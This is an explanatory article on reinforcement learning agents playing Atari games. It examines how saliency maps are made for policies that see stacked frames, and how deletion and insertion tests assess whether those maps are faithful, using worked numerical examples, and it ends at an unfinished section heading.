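# Deletion tests of saliency maps for reinforcement learning policies that see a stack of frames

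## Policies, frame stacks and saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a neural network's input. It gives each part of the input a score intended to measure how much that part mattered for the network's output. Researchers first drew such maps for image classifiers and later for networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, collects rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned them.

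In the Atari game Breakout, a standard example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring for each brick that breaks. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent to play Breakout and made saliency maps for it. The maps highlight the ball and the paddle, as a person would expect. At one point they also highlight the far left of the wall for about 70 frames, while the agent opens a tunnel there to send the ball above the bricks.

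Both maps look right, but there is no independent record of what the network relies on to compare them with. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found a way to check at least the tunnel. They trained their own Breakout agent, got a similar bright patch over a tunnel, and then mirrored the wall left to right in a version of the game whose internals they could edit. The patch did not follow the tunnel to the other side. When they shifted the wall sideways instead, the patch faded for shifts in one direction and grew stronger for shifts in the other.

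The experiment counts against the interpretation of the map that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. It leaves open whether the map scored the pixels correctly, since the network may well have depended on that gap only in that place. Deletion tests address only the question about pixels, by removing the highest-scored ones first and tracking how fast the network's output changes.

### What the agent computes

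At every moment the game is in some state, which for an Atari console means the contents of its memory and registers. The agent sees only an observation, the image on the screen, and chooses an action such as "left" or "fire". The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, usually the change in score. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action or a probability for each action. Many papers also call the network's input "the state", though strictly it is only an observation.

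An agent that chased immediate reward would play badly, because a good paddle move pays off only when the ball reaches the wall. What training tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from now until the episode ends at time $T$. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at time $t'$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value Greydanus and colleagues used, a point scored 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. Published game scores usually leave the discount out, so the number a paper reports differs from the one its agent learned to maximise.

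Three further quantities predict the return. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as

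$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the Q-values of left, stay and right are 10, 9 and 8, and the policy picks each action a third of the time. The state value is then 9 and the advantages are +1, 0 and −1. In a better position where all three Q-values are 20 higher, the state value rises to 29 but the advantages stay the same. A Q-value therefore mixes how good the situation is with how good the action is, and a saliency map of a Q-value mixes the two as well.

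Networks differ in what they output. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues outputs an estimated Q-value for each action, and the policy takes the action with the largest value. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues are actor-critic networks, in which the actor outputs action probabilities and the critic outputs the state value. The bright patch on the far left of the Breakout wall was in the critic's saliency map.

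### Four frames at once

A single screen of Breakout shows where the ball is but not whether it is rising or falling, and the paddle's best move depends on that. More generally, Mnih and colleagues note that many different situations inside the console produce the same picture, so an agent cannot tell which one it is in from the current screen alone. A policy could in theory take the whole history of screens and actions as its input, but in practice researchers give it a frame stack, which is the last few screens together. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that a frame stack lets an agent detect the direction in which things move.

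An Atari screen is 210 by 160 pixels in colour, refreshed 60 times a second. By convention, software converts it to grayscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84. With a frame skip of four, the agent chooses one action and the emulator repeats it for four screens, which saves computing time. In Space Invaders, however, the lasers blinked in step with this sampling and were invisible to the agent, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of three for that game. Current pipelines, such as the one in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), take the pixel-by-pixel maximum over the last two of the four screens, so that an object drawn in only one of them still shows up.

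If sixteen successive screens are numbered 1 to 16, the network's input holds four frames: the maximum of screens 3 and 4, of 7 and 8, of 11 and 12, and of 15 and 16. Half of the screens never reach the network. The sixteen screens span about a quarter of a second. The input is an array of 4 × 84 × 84, or 28,224 numbers, in which every screen position appears four times, once per frame. At the start of an episode, when there are not yet four frames to stack, the setup in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) fills the gaps with zeros (black frames). *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives four skipped and four stacked frames as today's defaults, and shows on five games that changing either number can shift DQN's scores a great deal.

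Most policies that see a stack of frames are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A colour photograph enters such a network as three channels (red, green and blue), and the four frames take the place of the colours. In the 2013 DQN, the first layer has 16 filters, each covering a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames. Each filter therefore has 256 weights and adds up 256 weighted inputs into one number. A filter with positive weights on the newest frame and negative weights on an older one responds to change between them. Because every filter sums over all four frames, the frames are mixed after one layer, and no later unit belongs to a single frame.

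Greydanus and colleagues developed their saliency method on Atari agents that receive one 80 by 80 frame at a time instead of a stack. These agents keep information about earlier frames in a recurrent layer, a memory that the network updates at each step.

### Ways of making the map

Write $x$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the output to be explained, say the Q-value of the chosen action. The oldest approach takes the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how much the output would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly. It is cheap, and on a frame stack it gives a separate score for each pixel of each frame. The maps tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

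$$S_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but with respect to the activations of a convolutional layer inside the network. If $A^k$ is the grid of activations that filter $k$ produces in that layer, and $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of $f$ over that grid, the map is $\max(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A^k)$, enlarged to the size of the screen. The network has already combined the frames by that layer, so Grad-CAM gives one map for the whole stack, which does not distinguish old frames from new ones.

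Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed into it and keeping the total the same from layer to layer. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, preferred it for their study of Atari agents because it produces sharper maps than gradient methods and takes less computation than methods that run the network many times.

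Those slower methods change the input and watch the output, which means they need no access to the network's insides. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, set several of them side by side. Occlusion is the simplest: cover a square patch with one colour, giving a changed input $x'$, and score the patch by the drop $f(x)-f(x')$. LIME first cuts the image into regions of similar pixels, blacks out many different combinations of regions, and fits a simple weighted model to the network's answers; the weights of that model are the scores. RISE uses $N$ random masks $M_k$, each of which keeps any given part of the image with probability $p$, and scores a pixel $i$ by how high the output was when the masks let it through:

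$$S_i=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_k)\,M_k(i)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the input by the mask pixel by pixel.

Greydanus and colleagues objected to covering things with a flat colour, because a gray square is itself a new object with edges. They blur instead. Around a chosen point the method blends the frame into a blurred copy of itself, so that the ball, for example, smears out and its position becomes uncertain. The score for the point is

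$$S=\tfrac12\,\lVert\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur applied, and $\pi_u$ is the vector of raw action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The procedure repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction, and an analogous formula with $V$ gives the critic's map. Only the current frame changes. All earlier frames stay intact, which for a recurrent agent means that its memory does too. Anyone who carries the method over to a frame stack has to decide whether to blur the spot in the newest frame alone or in all four.

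The blur score adds up changes across all actions. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, saw a defect in that. In a chess position where the engine Stockfish plays its bishop to b6, removing White's queen changes the prospects of every move, so the queen lights up although it plays no part in the bishop's tactic. Their method, SARFA, keeps only effects that are specific to the chosen action. It turns the Q-values into proportions with a softmax and measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the chosen action's share after the perturbation. It then measures how much the shares of the remaining actions shifted among themselves, as a divergence $D_{KL}$ that is zero if nothing shifted, and combines the two:

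$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A pixel or piece scores high only if removing it lowers the policy's preference for the chosen action and leaves the other actions in roughly the same proportions to one another. Huber and colleagues print $K$ as the divergence itself, which would reverse its effect, so the original paper is a better basis for code. For Atari, Puri and colleagues reused the trained agents of Greydanus and colleagues, so those maps too come from policies that receive one frame at a time.

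### Faithful maps and plausible ones

Saliency methods often disagree about the same screen. Keeping the map that makes the most sense confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. A Breakout map centred on the ball is plausible whatever the network does, because people would watch the ball.

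For reinforcement learning agents, most of the early evidence about saliency maps came from human judgments. Greydanus and colleagues (2018) showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents that played about equally well. One had learned from frames with "hint pixels" at the top that gave away an expert's move, and the other had learned from frames with random hints. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 35.5% of the students picked the one trained with random hints after watching plain video, and 58.1% picked it after seeing saliency maps. We know the maps revealed a real difference because the researchers had planted the hint pixels themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which the 2018 study verified its maps.

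Puri and colleagues gave chess puzzles to forty players, who solved 56.67% of them with no map, 72.41% with SARFA maps, and 40.84% with maps from the blur method's formula. This is good evidence that SARFA maps help people solve chess puzzles, but weak evidence about Stockfish, since a map that faithfully marked every piece the engine's evaluation depends on might well obscure the tactic and make the puzzle harder. Their second test, which scored maps against the pieces that three expert players had marked as important, is also weak evidence about Stockfish.

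Jacovi and Goldberg make the general case with an invented example, in which a fake explainer for a text classifier highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Asking people whether a map is faithful does not help either, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the map.

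Even so, researchers commonly trusted saliency maps without testing them. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found further experimental support for three. They also tested an agent on Amidar, a maze game, where the score display was strongly salient. When they altered the displayed score during play, the agent's reward fell by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the saliency on the display stayed much the same.

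Saliency maps can still reflect what a policy relies on. Beylier and colleagues added up saliency by object in Breakout and found that about 60% of it fell on the bricks for DQN and a close relative, against about 20% for two actor-critic algorithms. When they recoloured the bricks, the first two agents lost nearly all their reward and the other two performed as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display hurt none of the four. This test checks the maps against the network's behaviour without a human judge, but it is coarse. It supports the ranking of whole objects and gives little evidence about individual pixels or frames.

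A finer check needs a substitute for the missing ground truth. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program, so researchers can compare gradient maps with a mechanism they know completely. However, that mechanism is the console's, and knowing it doesn't make a policy trained to play on the console any easier to interpret. For trained networks, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as measurable only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

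One such proxy is erasing the supposedly important parts of the input, which is the closest to testing what a saliency map is meant to show. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, that the field relies on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Independence is clearly doubtful for a frame stack. In Breakout, the ball's direction can be seen only by comparing frames, so erasing the ball from one frame also changes what can be inferred from the other three.

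## What a deletion score measures

A deletion test needs a trained network, one input and a saliency map for that input. It goes like this:

1. Run the network on the intact input and pick the output to follow, for instance the probability of the action that the policy prefers.
2. Sort the pixels by their saliency scores, highest first.
3. Overwrite the top few per cent with a fill value, such as black.
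4. Run the network on the damaged input and record the same output, even if the network now prefers a different action.
5. Overwrite the next few per cent as well, record again, and continue until nothing of the original input is left.
6. Plot the recorded outputs against the fraction of pixels removed. This plot is the deletion curve, and the area under it is the deletion score.

If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the curve drops early and the area under it is small, so a lower score is better. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues note in *Learn to Rank* (2026) that only the order of the pixels affects the score. Two maps that rank the pixels alike get the same score, even if one gives its top pixel a hundred times the weight of the next and the other gives it only slightly more.

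Suppose a Breakout policy gives "left" a probability of 0.90 on a screen cut into four patches, which hold the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the border. Two saliency maps rank the patches differently, and the probability of "left" falls as follows:

| Order of removal | Intact | 1 gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1: ball, paddle, bricks, border | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
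| Map 2: border, bricks, ball, paddle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The scores come from the trapezoid rule, which joins the points with straight lines. With $L$ steps and $f_k$ for the output after step $k$,

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

For Map 1 this is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.35 + 0.275 + 0.25) = 0.38. Both curves start at 0.90 and end at 0.25, because deletion starts with the same intact screen and ends with the same blank one for every map. The curves can therefore differ only between those two points.

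### Pixel flipping, AOPC and insertion

The procedure grew out of pixel flipping, an earlier check that flipped single pixels in binary images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They overwrote one region of 9 by 9 pixels at a time with random values, and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, on the grounds that the order of the irrelevant regions hardly matters. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

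$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and the angle brackets average over all images. The formula subtracts the curve's average height from its starting value, so a higher AOPC is better. Map 1 gets 0.48 and Map 2 gets 0.28. Schinagl and colleagues average the outputs after each removal but leave out the intact image's output, which lowers Map 1's deletion score from 0.38 to 0.30. Such differences shrink as the steps get finer, but they are a reason not to compare scores across papers.

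Samek and colleagues called their order "most relevant first". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) traces the reverse order, least relevant first, to later work by Arras and colleagues. Under the reverse order, a good map's curve stays high for as long as possible.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) named the deletion score and added the insertion score in *RISE*. They objected to tests that compare a map with a box people have drawn around the object. Such tests reward maps that look plausible to people, so a map that marks the road fails even if the classifier recognises cars by the road. Insertion starts from an input with its content blanked or blurred, restores the highest-scored pixels first and takes the area under the curve, so higher is better. Suppose the Breakout policy gives "left" 0.70 when only the ball is visible and 0.80 when only the paddle is missing. The remaining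 values follow from the table. Map 1's insertion curve is then 0.25, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, with a score of 0.73, and Map 2's is 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, with a score of 0.48.

If the insertion and deletion tests use the same fill value, insertion is least-relevant-first deletion run backwards, because restoring only the ball gives the same screen as deleting everything except the ball. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy for insertion, so their two scores are not related in this way.

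### From a low score to a faithful map

To get from "Map 1 scored 0.38" to "Map 1 is faithful", one has to accept four premises:

- Overwriting pixels takes away the information in them and does nothing else.
- The network's output on the damaged input reflects the computation that it performs on normal inputs.
- The recorded output is the decision that the map is supposed to explain.
- The order of removal caused the early drop, and not simply the amount removed.

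All four can fail, and small examples show how.

Overwriting can add information. If the test paints the bricks black, the policy sees a Breakout screen without bricks, and it may have learned to play differently there. The drop in "left" would then be a sensible response to a new situation, and would be weak evidence of how much the policy relied on the bricks in the original one.

Overwriting a patch can also fail to remove information. Suppose that patches P and Q each suffice for the policy to give "left" a probability of 0.90, that without both it gives 0.25, and that patches R and S have no effect. Removing only P or only Q then changes nothing. Deleting P and Q first produces the curve 0.90, 0.90, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and a score of 0.49, the lowest, and therefore best, possible here. Deleting in the order P, R, S, Q produces 0.90 four times and then 0.25, for a score of 0.82. The insertion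 score is 0.82 for both orders, which is the maximum, because P alone restores the full output. Only the deletion score therefore distinguishes a map that ranks both patches first from a map that ranks only one of them first. A frame stack contains many such pairs, since a paddle that stands still appears in the same place in all four frames.

Whether the map that marks only P is unfaithful depends on whether the map is meant to show which pixels are enough for the output or which pixels the output depends on. Researchers who work on text measure the first with sufficiency, the loss in output when only the marked words remain, and the second with comprehensiveness, the loss when the marked words are removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two criteria can rank the same two explanations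 in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that whoever chooses a test has to justify how it fills the gap. This seems right for policies. Someone who wants to know which objects an agent could lose sight of without harm should care about dependence, and a map that marks only P is then the wrong answer.

The damaged input may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike any input the network was trained on. If a policy's output collapses to 0.25 whenever a black square appears anywhere on the screen, every deletion order produces 0.90, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and a score of 0.33. A random map of this policy therefore scores better than Map 1, which scored 0.38 on a policy that degraded more gradually. For the same reason, a difference in deletion scores between two agents need not mean that one agent's maps are more faithful.

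Even in the worked example, the recorded probability can fall without changing the agent's decision. After the ball has gone, "left" has a probability of 0.40. If the other three actions share the remaining 0.60 equally, "left" is still the most likely action, and it remains so at 0.30. An agent that always takes its most probable action would therefore keep moving left after losing both the ball and the paddle, although the curve has fallen by two thirds. An agent that samples its actions according to their probabilities would start to behave differently as soon as the probabilities changed. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, include a measure that avoids this ambiguity by recording the fraction of the input one has to remove before the decision changes. For networks that output Q-values, Huber and colleagues had to measure the value of the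 situation and the value of the action separately in their Atari benchmark.

Any order of removal eventually blanks the screen, so any order produces some drop. A random-order control, which runs the same test with a random ranking, shows how much of the drop comes from the amount removed. Suppose that random orders of the four Breakout patches give 0.90, 0.73, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.25 on average, for a score of 0.56. Map 1 does much better than that, but Map 2, at 0.63, does worse. Samek and colleagues found this with a real network: on one of their three image collections, gradient maps did worse than a random order of regions. They attributed this to the images, which came from a different collection from the one the classifier had trained on. Zhou and Shah tested a sentiment classifier on film reviews, using comprehensiveness averaged over successive removals, which amounts to AOPC. Gradient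 maps scored 0.327 and random rankings 0.218, so deleting words at random achieved two thirds of the gradient maps' score.

Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a good map as one whose curve falls faster than it would under a random ordering. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for models that process documents, runs deletions in all three orders (most relevant first, least relevant first and random), which is good practice.

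### Testing a map with the operation that made it

The first step of a deletion test covers the highest-scored patch and measures the drop in output. An occlusion map scores every patch this way and ranks the one with the largest drop first, so no other map can do better on that step if the patch size, fill value and output are the same. A comparison with gradient maps therefore favours occlusion from the start.

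Zhou and Shah supported this objection with a proof that occlusion is optimal on two measures that remove one word at a time. One of these measures is the rank correlation between a map's scores and the drops from deleting each word alone. Occlusion gets a perfect 1.000 on it, and LIME gets 0.527. Huber and colleagues compared only maps made by perturbing the input. They used insertion alone in their benchmark because deletion was too similar to how such maps are made.

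The objection is weaker after the first step, because a cumulative test also measures the effect of removing several patches together, which occlusion does not. In the example with the redundant patches, occlusion gives all four patches a score of zero, so its ranking is arbitrary. Its deletion score averages 0.71 over all possible orders, compared with 0.49 for a map that found both P and Q. Zhou and Shah make the same point with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", in which no single word is needed for a positive classification. On their cumulative measure, occlusion scored 0.509 and LIME, which fits its scores to many combinations of deletions, scored 0.682. These figures are evidence against the argument in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) that Value Zeroing, which scores features by zeroing them,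 should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion when the test measures the change in probability.

Switching to insertion does not remove the overlap either. The random masks of RISE leave fragments of the image on a black background, much like the inputs halfway through an insertion test. RISE had the top insertion scores in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). That may have another cause, since *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes the strength of RISE on insertion to its spread-out maps, which bring back more of the secondary evidence. Both papers favour deletion over insertion because the first steps dominate either score, and those steps stay close to the real image in deletion but close to an arbitrary blank image in insertion.

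The circularity objection is sound for single removals but only partly sound for a full curve. It also does not apply to every kind of map. Samek and colleagues pointed out that layer-wise relevance propagation had no built-in advantage in their test, because its rule for dividing up the output does not involve perturbing regions. Winning a deletion test is therefore better evidence of faithfulness for a gradient or propagation map than for an occlusion map.

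### Maps built to score well

If a low deletion score meant a faithful map, we could make maps by searching for the deletion order with the best score. Zhou and Shah ran such a search for text, building each ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. Their objective combined deletion and insertion. The search scored 0.740 on the cumulative deletion measure, where higher is better, and LIME scored 0.682.

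A search for rankings that score well on the test might find ones that merely exploit it. Zhou and Shah checked for this by giving film reviews random labels and planting in each a word that revealed its label, so that a classifier could succeed only by using the planted words. The search ranked those words highest every time. In a harder version, where the clues were swaps of common words such as "a" for "the", 60% of the words it ranked highest were the right ones, about as many as for LIME and SHAP. They found no strong evidence that the search was exploiting the test.

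Cheating is easier with images, probably because a mask over thousands of pixels can form patterns of its own. Schinagl and colleagues, who train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, rank whole regions during training partly to suppress single-pixel shortcuts. Zhang and McMillan (2025) deliberately looked for such a cheat in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. Their optimiser adjusts five nested masks, which replace between 10% and 90% of a photograph, to maximise the classifier's output for its original answer on each masked picture. The saliency map is the average of the five masks. On the network VGG16 and ImageNet photographs, this map had an insertion score of 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method.

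To examine how the network reached its answer, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels (the outputs of individual filters) in a late layer while the network saw the intact photograph. They always chose the channel whose loss hurt the answer most, and stopped when the answer's probability had fallen by half. With those channels still off, they ran the insertion test again. Maps from the existing methods kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion scores, while the optimised maps kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any score. With the optimised maps, the masked pictures were producing the right answer largely through parts of the network that had not been essential to it on the intact photograph, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. In another check, the optimiser started from a black picture and still found patterns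 that convolutional networks assigned to the requested category in at least 92.8% of cases.

Zhang and McMillan changed the optimiser to block updates that moved the network's internal activations further from their normal values. The insertion score on VGG16 then fell from 0.729 to 0.512, and the share that survived without the essential channels fell to 36%. Most of the gain over existing methods had therefore come from rerouting.

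The experiment directly undermines the premise that outputs on damaged inputs reflect the normal computation. However, the optimiser targeted only insertion, and its deletion score on VGG16, 0.185, was worse than that of every existing method in the comparison. This is a practical reason to report both scores. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, showed the reverse pattern in the same comparison on ImageNet, with the best deletion scores on both networks and the worst insertion scores. All the experiments used image classifiers, so whether policies can be exploited in the same way is an open question.

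### Four choices for a test on a policy

A deletion test depends on how it removes features and which aspect of the model's behaviour it tracks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts explanation methods by the same choices. Both are harder to make for a policy that sees a stack of frames, and the stack adds a choice that does not arise with an image classifier.

A joint mask removes a screen position from all four frames, while a per-frame mask chooses positions separately in each frame. Deletion scores can rank saliency maps differently under the two masks. In Breakout, removing the ball from the newest frame leaves its earlier positions visible, from which a policy may be able to estimate its current position.

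Published deletion tests remove pixels by replacing them with black, the game's background, a mean, a blur or random noise. Many Atari games have a nearly black background, so replacing an object with black can erase it neatly, but it can also produce a valid screen from a different moment of the game.

A deletion test can measure the change in the chosen action's probability, its Q-value, its advantage or the state value, or it can check only whether the preferred action changes. A map of what makes a situation good should differ from a map of what makes "left" better than "right", and each needs to be tested on the output it explains.

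**Whether the agent goes on playing.** Every test in this section is a one-step test, which damages a recorded input and reads the network's output once. In a closed-loop test, the agent acts on the damaged screens, its actions change what it sees next, and the result is the return at the end of the episode. The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. A fall in the probability of "left" from 0.90 to 0.40 may not lower the return if the ball is still far away and the paddle has time to correct its course, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 that recurs on every screen may eventually cause the agent to lose a life.

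## Which output to read: the action, its advantage or the state's value

A deletion test on an image classifier measures changes in the probability of the predicted class. The simplest way to apply the test to a policy is to treat the agent's chosen action as the correct class.

### The chosen action as a class label

Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, ran a deletion test on a DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man. Because a DQN outputs Q-values rather than probabilities, Sundar converted the Q-values into shares with a softmax and tracked the chosen action's share while removing 9-by-9 patches from the screen. The score was AOPC, the average drop from the starting value, over all the frames of one episode.

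Object saliency, which Sundar favours, scored highest of the five methods. It divides the screen into objects, paints over each one with the background and records how the Q-value of the chosen action changes. Grad-CAM scored lowest, and its score was negative at some later steps, meaning the chosen action had a larger share on the damaged screens than on the intact ones.

Sundar's explanation is that Grad-CAM suits networks that map images to labels. A classifier learns features that go with "horse", whereas a DQN learns to make its reward predictions consistent from one step to the next, and the screens on which it chooses "up" may have little in common. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The problem may instead be that Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for pellets a few pixels wide. Object saliency also had an advantage in this test because it is a form of occlusion.

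Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, applied deletion and insertion to a DQN that steers a household robot with three actions (forward, turn left and turn right). They froze the trained DQN and added a second output branch that learned to predict the DQN's action and produces an attention map. For deletion, they measured how often the branch still predicted the DQN's action as they removed the highest-scored regions. Their maps beat a random order and VisualBackProp, which merges the activations of the convolutional layers into one map.

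However, this test measures the accuracy of the added branch. The Q-values that decide where the robot goes affect the curve only through the label. The result is therefore good evidence that the attention maps are faithful to the branch, but weaker evidence that they are faithful to the DQN, which shares the branch's early layers but not its later ones.

Treating the chosen action as a class label has another problem, which neither study's score can fix. A screen of Ms. Pac-Man has no correct action in the way that a photograph of a horse has a correct label. The chosen action may be a mistake, or one of several equally good moves. Many policies are close to indifferent between actions. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for a trained agent on the game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the average difference between the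 best and second-best actions was about 0.04. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) calls this difference the action gap and describes it as often quite small in deep reinforcement learning.

In Seaquest, the gap between the actions' Q-values is about 0.3% of the state value. A curve of the chosen action's Q-value therefore reflects almost entirely the state's value, and a very small disturbance can change which action has the highest Q-value.

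### Reading one deletion in several ways

Suppose a Breakout policy gives Q-values of 10.0 to left, 9.8 to stay and 9.5 to right, and always takes the action with the highest one. The table shows how three invented deletions would affect five possible readings.

| Input | Q-values (left, stay, right) | Q-value of left | Softmax share of left | Advantage of left | Lead of left over best rival | Action taken |
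|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.0, 9.8, 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.41 | 0.23 | +0.2 | left |
| Bricks deleted | 5.0, 4.8, 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.41 | 0.23 | +0.2 | left |
| Ball deleted | 9.7, 9.9, 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.2 | stay |
| Paddle deleted | 9.7, 9.9, 8.0 | 9.7 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.2 | stay |

Deleting the bricks halves the Q-value of moving left, but the agent still moves left. The Q-value falls because a screen without bricks offers fewer points whatever the agent does. Deleting the ball lowers the same Q-value by only 3%, but the agent now stays where it is. The Q-value therefore suggests that the bricks matter far more than the ball, which is true for the agent's estimate of the state's value, but the ball matters more for its choice of action.

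The advantage column needs a stand-in for the state's value. For a policy that always takes its best action, the strict state value equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage on an intact screen is always zero. The column instead uses

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}Q(s,a')$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The mean Q-value is 9.77 on the intact screen, 4.77 without the bricks and 9.70 without the ball. The advantage of left therefore stays at 0.23 when the bricks go and falls to 0 when the ball goes.

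The advantage works well for the bricks and the ball, but not for the paddle. Deleting the paddle makes the Q-value of right collapse, which lowers the mean, so the advantage of left rises to 0.50 even though the agent has stopped choosing left. The softmax share of left also rises slightly for the same reason. Only the lead over the best rival action changes sign exactly when the agent's choice changes. That lead seems the best single number to plot when testing why an agent chose one action over another, though the studies in this section mostly plot something else.

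Softmax shares of Q-values also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in the game by ten would turn the intact Q-values into 100, 98 and 95 and raise the share of left from 0.41 to 0.88, although the agent would play in exactly the same way. Actor-critic networks output real action probabilities, so their shares are meaningful. Their raw scores (logits) mean little individually, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues built their blur maps from logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. If blurring a region shifted every logit equally, the region would appear on such a map even though the policy had not changed.

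SARFA handles the shared shift, but another of its choices is open to dispute. In the chess position that Puri and colleagues used, removing a black pawn on c6 does not change the value of the bishop's move to b6 but raises the value of moving it to b4. SARFA gives the pawn a low score because the pawn does not affect the move being explained. That score helps explain what makes b6 a strong move, but not why the engine prefers b6 to b4, since the pawn is part of what keeps the value of b4 lower. A deletion test that measures the chosen move's lead over the best alternative would count the pawn as important and penalize SARFA for scoring it low.

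Shapley values divide a total among features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations. Work that applies them to reinforcement learning separates these questions more formally. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour (its action probabilities), its predictions (its estimates of what will follow) and its outcomes (usually the expected return). *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that attributing a value function to features explains only its predictions, and has no relation to how the agent behaves or performs. Attributing the policy to features explains the agent's decisions but not its performance. The same limits should apply to one-step deletion curves, whether they track a Q-value or an action probability.

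### Five methods on four Atari games

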